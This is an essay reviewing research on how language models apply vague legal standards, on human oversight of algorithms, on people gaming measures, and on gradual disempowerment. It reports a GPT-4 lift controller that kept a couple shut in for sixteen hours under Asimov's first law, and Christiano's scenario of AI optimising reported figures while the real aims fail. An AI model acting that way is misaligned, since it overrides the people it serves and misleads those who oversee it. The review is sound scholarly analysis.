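Language models can give useful answers about what vague words cover. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, one American appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found the answer helpful. Lawyers have long used a ban on vehicles in a park to show how much interpretation a simple rule can need. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers asked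 GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other items were vehicles, and its answers matched people's reasonably well. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines the harder question of whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness.

An organisation needs a model to answer individual questions sensibly, but it also needs the model to give similar answers in similar cases and to give weight to the circumstances that the standard makes relevant.

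### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from Princeton by He, Nadeem and colleagues, reports the most detailed test of whether models agree with each other. The researchers took the "constitution" that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its Claude models, and turned it into 56 rules about what a chatbot's reply must or must not do. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then each read 1,000 real conversations between users and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule.

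For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, over a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed over a rule against torture and degrading treatment in only 24%.

These percentages treat a single dissenter the same as an almost even split. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, a measure from information theory. If a share p of the models answer yes, the entropy of their answers is

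H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a user asks about medieval prisons, and the reply describes the rack without comment. If four of the five models judge that the reply complies with the rule on torture and one judges that it doesn't, p is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 0.72. The entropy is 0 if all five agree and 0.97 if they split three to two. An even split would give the maximum of 1, but five models can't split evenly. A rule's score is its average entropy over all the conversations. The equality rule scored 0.81, so the models were usually close to evenly divided about it.

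Entropy measures agreement, which is different from being right. Five models that all make the same mistake score 0.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic's principles mostly told a model to compare two replies and choose the one that did better on some value, such as freedom or equality. He and colleagues turned these comparisons into absolute requirements. If a chatbot supplies a spreadsheet formula that a user asked for, a literal reader would say the reply breaks the rule because it doesn't recognise a right to universal equality, while another reader would say the rule doesn't apply. People would have trouble with this too, but the study didn't have people judge the same conversations. The five models were also fairly small, and much better ones now exist. The result is therefore good evidence that these rules need interpretation,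 but much weaker evidence that models can't apply a well-drafted standard.

A model can also understand a standard's words but apply it without a sense of proportion. In a 2024 dialogue that He and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that there was a deadly virus outside, it shut a couple in the lift for their safety. It was still keeping the doors closed sixteen simulated hours later, when one of the couple was in tears.

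One way to make models more consistent is to give them all the same instruction for interpreting a rule, without changing the rule itself. To test this, He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions, based on principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. One told the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another told it to serve the rule's purpose. They tried the instructions on the five rules the models had disagreed on most. The best instruction for the equality rule reduced its entropy from 0.81 to 0.55, and the best for a rule against making assumptions about the user reduced that rule's entropy from 0.59 to 0.40. No instruction was best for every rule.

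An organisation could use this method to make more consistent decisions without amending its policy. But someone still has to choose between a narrow and a broad reading of "degrading", which changes which replies are acceptable. If that choice appears only in a prompt, the policy drifts in practice, much as a law does when programmers make choices in coding it.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

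He and colleagues also tried rewording the rules themselves. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the 12 reading instructions in turn to simulate 12 readers. For the five rules on which these readers disagreed most, a smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers measured how far the readers disagreed about each version.

They tried two ways of producing the new wordings. In the simpler one, the small model saw three conversations that had divided the readers and wrote ten revisions. The program kept the revision with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until the improvement was negligible. In the other, the researchers trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each revision of

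0.8 × agreement + 0.2 × similarity

Agreement is 1 minus the average entropy, and similarity is higher when the revision changes fewer characters. The similarity term was meant to keep the model's revision close to the original rule.

Rule 2 originally said that a reply "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and inhuman or degrading treatment. The revision that the researchers selected says a reply "must not promote or condone" them. On 5,000 new conversations, the rule's average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. When one of 12 readers dissents, the entropy is 0.41, so the original score is what we would see if one reader dissented in about 64% of conversations and all 12 agreed in the rest. The equivalent figure for the revised rule is about 7%.

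The original rule required the chatbot to oppose abuses such as torture, while the revision only requires it not to promote or condone them. A reply that describes the rack without comment arguably fails the original rule but passes the revised one, as does the spreadsheet formula. Or suppose a user mentions that a cousin's employer has locked up the workers' passports, and asks for help with a birthday card for the cousin. The original rule requires the chatbot to speak against this treatment. The revised one lets it write the card and say nothing, unless a reader counts silence as condoning. The readers agreed more under the revision because most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and a reply that doesn't mention it can hardly promote it.

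The similarity score could not prevent this, because it counted characters. Adding "not" to "must" changes very few of them.

Seven annotators checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. They could score a revision 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The new Rule 2 averaged 0.43 and passed with a majority, so four or five of the seven saw no substantial change. They may have been thinking of the attitude behind the rule, since someone who opposes torture and someone who refuses to condone it sound much alike. The two versions differ when a reply could say nothing on the subject, but the annotators compared sentences, not conversations that would pass one version and fail the other.

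Another version of the experiment had produced a revision that kept the duty to act. It required replies to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" such treatment, and all seven annotators agreed that it mostly preserved the meaning. He and colleagues selected the prohibition because it had the lowest entropy among the versions that a majority of annotators accepted. In this case, choosing the wording that machines applied most consistently meant passing over one that people considered more faithful.

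The other four rules give a mixed picture:

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Selected revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, property and similar rights | must respect | must not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | must respect | must not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | must minimize | must prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
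| Long-term risks for humanity | must minimize | must prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Two more duties to act became prohibitions, but the two duties about humanity didn't, so agreement doesn't always require turning a duty into a prohibition. Those two may have become weaker in another way, since an action can reduce a risk without minimising it.

The simpler method sometimes went badly wrong. It rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require a "song or rhyme" promoting good behaviour in every reply. Six of the seven annotators rejected this absurd change and the other was unsure, but human review let the subtler change to Rule 2 through.

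Of all the evidence on language models, this experiment comes closest to showing drift in text from beginning to end. The wording changed because the machine readers had disagreed, and it moved toward what they applied consistently. But this was a laboratory experiment whose goal was to reduce disagreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision matches what the rule's author intended, and that vagueness can be worth keeping. It lets legislators who disagree pass a law together, for instance, and it leaves room for cases nobody foresaw. An organisation that cared about these things could reject the revision.

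### The same cases before judges and models

Posner and Saran compared models with human judges by giving them cases from earlier experiments. The first case, in *Judge AI*, was an appeal by a military officer convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. In the original experiment, 31 American federal judges each read one of four versions of the case. Each version included an earlier ruling, or precedent, that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The defendant was either remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Of these two factors, only the precedent was relevant to the appeal.

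Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-4o, the most advanced model available when they began. GPT-4o upheld the conviction significantly more often when the precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Among the judges, the defendant's character made a significant difference and the precedent did not. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. The model's decisions were closer to those of the 91 law students who took part in a later version of the experiment.

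The researchers also had difficulty making the model decide differently. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, but sympathy still didn't affect its decisions. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the formal law to a ruling's consequences, it still upheld the conviction and gave realist-sounding reasons for following the precedent. Its answers varied with the defendant's character only when they asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar.

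Newer models mostly gave similar results. In 12 of 14 further tests with different models and settings, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. Some models did respond to the defendant's character when they could read the full documents. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some cues.

So models tend to favour the letter of the law over sympathy. But this experiment provides little evidence about whether they can apply a standard, because sympathy was legally irrelevant in this appeal, and a model that ignores an irrelevant fact may still weigh relevant ones well.

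The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), is a better test because it compares a rule with a standard. It used a case about a car accident in which a driver had badly injured a friend. The two lived in the same state, either Kansas or Nebraska, and had the accident in the other. A court had valued the friend's pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half of the versions, the case was in a Wyoming court, which had to follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in a South Dakota court, which had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* treated the law of the pair's home state as the correct answer under the standard.

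Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide a case, and 52% of the time they reached the answer the experiment's designers intended. GPT-5 reached that answer in all 200 runs, half of which used a standard instead of a rule. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges followed the rule more often than the standard, by 32 percentage points on one estimate, although a simpler comparison found no statistically significant difference.

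Some judges made mistakes, such as confusing where the injured friend lived. Others may have been trying to avoid an unjust result. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, whereas 46% would have if they had all given the designers' answers. They avoided the cap more often under the standard than under the rule, perhaps because the standard gave them a respectable way to do it. Someone who thinks judges should stick to the law will see this as a failure, while a legal realist may see it as the purpose of having a standard.

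Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard had only one correct answer. It lists several factors for a court to consider, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the rental car and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and because the driver might have lived in Nebraska only as a result of having been in prison there. That argument may be poor, but a standard encourages judges to weigh facts in this way.

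GPT-5 may therefore have earned its perfect score by considering all the connections and finding the shared home state decisive each time. Or it may have replaced "most significant relationship" with "the state where both parties live", which is a rule. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the shared home state was the expected answer in every South Dakota version. The distinction matters because an older model, GPT-4.1, apparently chose the home state whatever the law said. It also scored 100% under the standard, but 0% under Wyoming's rule.

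A harder test would change the facts gradually. The two people might have met that morning, or one of them might have moved to the state a week before the trip. Good judges would change their answer at some point, though they might disagree about where. If a model's answer never changed, the law would still contain a standard, but a court using the model would be applying a rule. That would be drift in practice, even though the model can interpret the standard.

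*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether models can weigh competing considerations. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

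If this holds for current models, whoever writes the prompt decides which consideration takes priority before seeing any case. That resembles the Dutch agencies in which discretion moved from front-line officials to system designers. But all three models are now old, and developers may be able to fix this weakness. The results in *Silicon Formalism* don't suggest that they were fixing it, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100% and some weaker models were more like the judges. Newer models have since replaced those two, so the question is still open.

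Models look better in criminal sentencing, where judges have a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Suppose three judges would give the same offender two, four and six years. On average, they are 16 months away from their own mean of four years, while a model that suggests four and a half is only six months away. An offender's sentence would then depend less on which judge heard the case. But a model can stay close to the average by learning the usual sentence for an offence. If the judge who chose two years noticed something important that the others missed, this measure would still count the shorter sentence as an error.

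### Ability and incentive

Even if models become as good as experienced officials at applying standards, an organisation might still prefer rules, because other people have to check its decisions. An auditor can confirm in seconds that an applicant earned less than 1,200 euros, but has to read the file and decide the case again to confirm that the applicant took "reasonable steps" to find work.

In the agency with a million cases, suppose that checking a decision costs 5 euros under the rule and 50 under the standard, because a person has to decide the case afresh. If auditors and appeal bodies check 5% of decisions, the yearly costs are:

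- under the rule, 1 million euros for decisions and 0.25 million for checks
- under the standard, 2 million for decisions and 2.5 million for checks

The rule now saves 3.25 million a year, mostly in checking costs, compared with 49 million before language models. Language models therefore still remove most of the cost pressure to use rules. But if a person has to check every decision, the rule costs 6 million and the standard costs 52 million, so the rule saves 46 million, almost as much as before. People usually propose human review as protection against rigid machines, but requiring it could restore much of the incentive to write rigid rules.

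A model's explanation can make its decision easier to check, but only if the auditor can trust the explanation. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The war crimes experiment suggests that judges' written reasons have the same problem, since none of the judges mentioned sympathy. But people generally accept that a judge has the authority to decide a close case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that plausible text isn't enough to make an interpretation legitimate, and that supporters of language models have no convincing account of what else is needed. An agency that expects this complaint may prefer a rule, because a rule leaves it less interpretation to defend.

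The design of *Silicon Formalism* shows how testing can have the same effect. To score the judges, the original researchers needed a correct answer under the standard, so they treated the shared home state as the answer even though the law lists other considerations. A company that tests its own model also needs a correct answer, and if it trains the model to do well on such a test, the model will learn the rule in the answer key. OpenAI's advice to avoid words like "generally" in moderation policies and the Princeton researchers' choice of the lowest entropy also favour norms whose results are easy to check.

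An organisation can also check how a model applies a standard by having a panel of experts judge a sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, then comparing their judgments with those answers. It can accept some disagreement, provided that the model disagrees with the experts no more than they disagree with one another. This takes more work than looking up a number, but the organisation only has to do it for a sample.

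Organisations also have reason to prefer standards, because people exploit precise rules. If a platform bans a list of insults, users will invent new spellings, and if a grant goes to firms with fewer than 50 employees, some firms will stop hiring at 49. A standard such as "abusive" or "genuinely small" is harder to get around. The main argument against standards has often been the cost of applying them. A cheap model removes much of that cost, so some organisations might replace rules that people are evading with standards.

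Commercial pressure could lead companies to keep vague standards or to replace them with precise rules. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, advertise an AI arbitrator that they say reduces the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, and they promise predictable results. At that price, companies could afford to argue about what "reasonable efforts" requires, and so could keep such clauses. But a company that buys the service for its predictability may prefer a delivery date and a fixed penalty in its next contract.

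Posner and Saran suggest that AI, subject to review by human judges, might decide certain low-stakes disputes that people can resolve by applying rules mechanically. This is a sensible precaution if models are bad at weighing circumstances, but it would limit the savings from automation to disputes governed by mechanical rules. A court or agency with a large backlog and a vague statute would then have a good reason to ask the legislature for a more precise statute, even if the model could have applied the existing one.

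## Why a simplified rule is hard to undo

If an agency replaced a vague standard with a simpler rule because its old software couldn't apply the standard, it might keep the rule even though it could now buy a language model that can. Staff have got used to the rule, the people it governs have adapted to it, and other computer systems may depend on it. The agency may also have stopped recording the facts that the old standard relied on. Most of the evidence on these obstacles comes from risk scores, rankings and payment software, though some newer studies test chatbots and medical AI.

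### Staff who are supposed to catch the mistakes

Governments often promise that a person will be able to overrule the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that provide for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the research doesn't support any of these approaches.

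An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion can do more, but the studies Green relies on suggest they often use it badly. Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people overlook problems when an automated system raises no alert, and follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Fussey and Murray found in 2020 that London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges overruled risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

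Software that leaves out a consideration may also make officials less likely to restore it. In other experiments, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score in simulated cases gave risk more weight relative to everything else. Suppose a judge has to balance the danger of releasing a defendant against the harm of the defendant losing a job. The score covers only the danger, and seeing it may make the judge think less about the job, even though the judge formally has as much discretion as before.

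Explaining the algorithm to officials doesn't reliably help, because in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green does cite one encouraging case, in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, perhaps because they also had the original report about the family.

More recent evidence about judges is less worrying. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. So judges can resist a machine's advice, but in this trial seeing it made no significant difference to their error rates.

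Much of the older research may also exaggerate automation bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. Several of the positive results came from online workers, who had little reason to be careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that West Point cadets followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

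But even experienced staff can miss a mistake in their own field. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult questions about food stamps. Those without a chatbot got 49% right, while those who saw suggestions from a highly accurate one got 76% right.

The researchers also planted wrong suggestions, which lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on questions that unaided caseworkers got right 38% of the time. On easy questions, the wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot had almost no relation to its accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

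One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older person could, but a younger adult without a disability could not. Questions like this, where the answer depended on the client's circumstances, were harder for caseworkers with or without suggestions. If software has dropped an exception, staff would need to catch cases like these. However, the caseworkers in the experiment helped people apply for many different programmes, and a specialist who decides food stamp cases all day might do better.

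Staff also need to understand a result before they can correct it. Griffiths and colleagues interviewed 90 Universal Credit claimants from 53 households and found that officials often could not explain why a payment had fallen or stopped.

Officials could also lose the skills needed to apply the old standard. The most direct tests of such loss come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

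Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software, and neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse after losing it. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss of skill. The doctors also kept doing the examinations themselves, so the trial can't show how quickly judgment would fade in an official who no longer sees cases and gets no practice.

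Ineffective oversight may even protect a bad rule, because managers can point to it when people complain. Green cites Austria's employment service, which called the algorithm it used to sort jobseekers objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, but also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. When the person using the system takes the blame, those who chose it have less reason to change it.

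### People who learn the measure

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the yearly U.S. News & World Report rankings. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), they describe schools that moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high test scores. Some schools also steered applicants with lower scores into part-time courses, because the ranking then counted only full-time students.

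Suppose a school has 200 students with test scores spread evenly between 150 and 170, so the median is 160. It moves the 50 with the lowest scores to a part-time course. The other 150 have scores from 155 to 170, so the median the school reports rises to 162.5. The school is teaching the same people, but anyone who judges its quality by the median will think it has improved.

A ranking can also become more accurate because people believe it. Imagine two equally good schools, one of which comes out ten places higher by chance. Strong applicants choose that school and employers visit it more often, so after a few years its graduates have better jobs. A researcher who checks the ranking against graduates' jobs will find that it predicted them well. But the ranking caused part of the difference it seemed to measure, and the check can't show how much.

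The U.S. News law school ranking shows how hard it is for those being measured to get rid of a measure. Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating with the ranking in November 2022. U.S. News changed its formula but continued to rank both schools from public data. Law schools were following a published formula, not software, so this is evidence about measures in general.

Borrowers adapt to credit scores too. An American score usually falls if someone uses a large share of their card limit. A person who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit can pay off $800 the day before the card company reports the balance. The credit file then shows 10% of the limit in use instead of 90%, even if the person spends the $800 again the next day. Other adaptations make the score more accurate. Someone who starts paying every bill on time to protect their score becomes a safer borrower. If lenders charge people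 with low scores more, the higher payments will also cause some of them to default, which makes the low scores look right.

A feature of a measure becomes harder to remove once honest people depend on it. American credit files can include a card on which the person is only an "authorised user", such as a husband on his wife's account. Companies began charging strangers to be added to the accounts of people with good credit records. In 2007, Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its credit score would ignore authorised-user accounts. It reversed the decision the following year because many spouses relied on these accounts, and tried to screen out the purchased places instead.

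Social media users who expect a filter to penalise "suicide" or "kill" write "unalive" instead, even when they want to discuss suicide prevention. After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users invented new spellings. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found in 2016 that posts with these spellings attracted more engagement.

A company may not notice that its filter has become worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users write 1,000 prohibited posts a day and the filter catches 800. Then users switch to spellings it doesn't recognise in 600 of those posts. The filter still catches 80% of the other 400, or 320 posts, which is only 32% of the total. If engineers test it on last year's labelled posts, it still scores 80%. Managers who see removals fall from 800 to 320 may conclude that users are behaving better. The company can fix this by labelling new posts regularly,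 but people will then adapt to the updated filter.

### Computers that accept a new rate but not a new month

Software can also limit which reforms a government considers. Griffiths reports that the Department for Work and Pensions repeatedly said Universal Credit's monthly assessment could not be changed. One minister called a change "not operationally deliverable". Neil Couling, the civil servant who ran the benefit, argued that staff would have to do the work by hand and that payments to millions of people would suffer. The department had made a similar argument in the Johnson case and later automated the correction, so such statements deserve some scepticism. Griffiths leaves open whether the technical problems are genuine or politically convenient.

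Officials also had a good reason to be cautious about changing the system. After the March 2020 lockdown, 3.7 million people applied for Universal Credit, around seven times the usual volume, and the department paid more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time, which Couling credited to automation. Critics replied that the older benefits would have coped as well with the same investment, and that 10,000 staff and thousands of civil servants borrowed from elsewhere had processed claims by hand.

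In 2022 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, blamed old computer systems for the government's failure to raise benefits further. Most had gone up by 3.1% that April, in line with inflation the previous September, but prices were by then rising at 7% a year. Sunak told Bloomberg that many systems "are built so it can only be done once a year" (Soteriou, 2022, *'Computer says no'*), and admitted that this sounded like an excuse. According to an earlier story in The Times, summarised by Civil Service World, a system from the 1980s could process only one increase a year for six older benefits.

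Critics disputed this explanation. The Independent's *‘Computer says no’* noted that Sunak had previously suggested a bigger increase would cost too much. Tetlow, responding to similar reports in *IT constraints can shape policy design*, accepted that the limits were real but called the decision a political choice. The Universal Credit system, which supported about 5.6 million people, could change rates very quickly, but older working-age benefits needed a few months' notice and the state pension was difficult to adjust more than once a year. Sunak had also announced a cut in national insurance, a payroll tax, that employers' software couldn't apply until July.

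Thérèse Coffey, the minister responsible for benefits, and Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, gave Parliament more detail that June on why an increase took about four months (Work and Pensions Committee, *The work of the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, 2022). Staff could load new rates only at weekends, when nobody needed the old systems for other work, and had to load them in sequence because some benefits affect others. The state pension system dated from 1989 and held records for about 11.5 million people.

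By the time of the hearing, the government had found another way to help. On 26 May it had announced a one-off cost of living payment, and the department built a new system to start paying it in July. So the old computers affected the form and timing of the help but did not prevent it.

The dispute was about the amount of a benefit rather than who qualifies, so it isn't a case of drift toward enforceability, but it helps explain why some rules are harder to change than others. Designers expect a benefit rate to change every year, but the monthly assessment affects how Universal Credit collects earnings data, calculates awards and schedules payments. Even in a modern system that can be updated with a new rate within days or weeks, a new definition of income can therefore be very expensive to introduce.

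### Facts that nobody kept

To find out whether a simplified rule ignores an important fact about people, researchers need to compare people who differ on that fact, which they can't do if nobody recorded it. Suppose an agency stops asking applicants whether they care for a relative. Ten years later, its files on 1,000 refused applicants contain their ages, addresses and incomes, but nobody can tell from them whether three of those applicants were carers or 300.

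Outcomes can also be missing, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the "selective label" problem. A court can find out whether the defendants it released committed crimes, but not whether the ones it jailed would have. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If a rule is too strict, its mistakes are among the people it turned away, so checking everyone else won't reveal them.

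Differences between decision-makers can partly show what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. If a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 80, the outcomes for the lenient judge's extra 20 give some indication of what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people. Software that applies one cut-off to everyone treats people more consistently, but it also removes this source of evidence.

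Old records can still show which omitted facts mattered. The same review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could overrule a risk tool. Some judges did better than the tool, and to find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the tool had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of how they would behave. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some of the missing facts were useful and others only misled people. The researchers could not have made this comparison without the case reports.

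An agency could keep such a test possible by sending a random 1% of cases to officials who still apply the old standard and record their reasons. For the agency with a million cases a year in the earlier example, this would cost 500,000 euros at 50 euros a decision, or about 1% of what it saved by automating a rule. The officials' decisions would have to take effect, partly because data protection law discourages agencies from collecting personal facts they don't use. Some applicants would then get a different decision because they were randomly selected, and the agency would have to defend that.

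### What has reversed these changes

Courts are most useful when the software has changed the practice but not the written rule. Robodebt's averaging conflicted with a statute, so people could rely on that statute to challenge their debts. When ministers have put the simplified rule into the regulations, claimants need a different argument. Johnson won because the result was irrational, but Griffiths reports that a series of later challenges to monthly assessment failed to meet that test.

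A claimant who wins may get only a more detailed rule. The correction after Johnson's case was another instruction that a computer could follow, and it did not restore officials' general power to decide which month a wage belonged to.

Public inquiries can examine the whole system and obtain documents that a single claimant would struggle to get, but they tend to come late. The Robodebt commission reported more than three years after the government had conceded the court case. Its findings may discourage a repeat, but they did not end the practice. Governments also set up inquiries only when a scandal is big enough to make them do so, and small losses spread over thousands of people may never cause such a scandal.

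Commercial losses can change a rule when the organisation that sets it also bears those losses. Even then, they favour stricter rules, because a lender sees the money it loses on defaults but not the profit it would have made from good borrowers it refused. Fannie Mae introduced a minimum credit score after heavy losses and kept it for 17 years. A benefits agency has even less financial reason to correct an unfair refusal, which saves it money unless the person appeals.

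Change is quicker when the same people control both the policy and the software. Meta's leaders relaxed the company's rules and filters in 2025 without having to wait for a court or a legislature, but they could reverse the decision just as easily. Change is also easier when the people affected are organised and can see the results. Baseball officials adjusted the automated strike zone after hearing from players, who have a union and see every pitch, whereas someone on Universal Credit usually sees only their own award.

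New data can remove the original reason for simplifying a rule. France got a better income figure by requiring every employer to calculate one, and Fannie Mae's software can now count rent payments. Both changes depended on information that fit a standard form, and on people or companies that were required or willing to supply it. Language models could make letters and caseworkers' notes usable too, if the agency still collects them.

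## What the evidence implies for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means people losing influence over most of their institutions, with no realistic way to get it back. Danielle Johnson's dispute over paydays, by contrast, was with one department, and she won. The fullest statement of the argument that gradual disempowerment could happen is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about much more capable future AI. The evidence from benefits, credit and moderation can test only parts of that argument.

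### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, if imperfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work, thought and consent, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is campaigning for it. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs healthy, educated workers, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

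AI that could do most human work would weaken institutions' dependence on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and workers spend much of that money on things they want, so companies produce those things. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, most people would have less say over what the economy produces. States would depend less on their citizens' taxes and so could be less responsive to them, as governments that live on oil revenue can be. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline along with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

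A remedy in one area can create a problem in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. People can still buy food and housing, but the state now supports its citizens instead of depending on their taxes, so they have less leverage over it. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying. All of this can happen without an AI system that seeks power, as long as managers and ministers keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better.

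*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their practical influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Both conditions could be met even if elections and rights of appeal still existed on paper.

Rules play a small part in the argument about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials use discretion to soften the letter of the law, and they worry that AI drafters might one day favour "machine-compatibility over human understanding". They expect the law to become too complicated for people to follow. Older software mostly encouraged simpler rules, as in Denmark, where policy calls for clear rules with few exceptions. Language models could reverse this, because they can check hundreds of conditions with little extra computation. Fannie Mae has already replaced a minimum credit score that anybody could understand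 with a risk standard that applicants can't work out for themselves.

### A world steered by what people can measure

The first part of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a related danger. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime. A police force can lower the reported figure by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report. Software that tries thousands of strategies and keeps whatever lowers the figure may well settle on the second. If companies and governments pursue all their goals this way, the figures could keep improving while people lose the ability to steer society toward what they actually want.

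In replies to readers, Christiano explained that the essay describes what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. Christiano's median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the failure the essay describes, the AI does not openly attack anyone, and any video people checked would still look fine. They could see that something was wrong only by understanding facts too complicated for them.

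Drift toward enforceability could make this kind of failure harder to criticise. As long as the law's aim is safety, a critic can show that a fall in reported burglaries hasn't made anyone safer. If the law is amended to require the police to reduce reports, the critic has to argue for a different law. Sharon Pantellerisco faced this difficulty in her case over four-weekly pay, which she lost because the legal test was about money, not hours.

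### Four premises and their support

To get from changes in rules to a loss of influence, an argument needs at least these four premises:

1. Officials, lenders and moderators use their judgment to protect people's interests where the written norm would fail them.
2. Norms fitted to machines leave less room for this judgment.
3. What the norms measure moves further and further from people's interests.
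4. People become less able to notice the gap and correct it.

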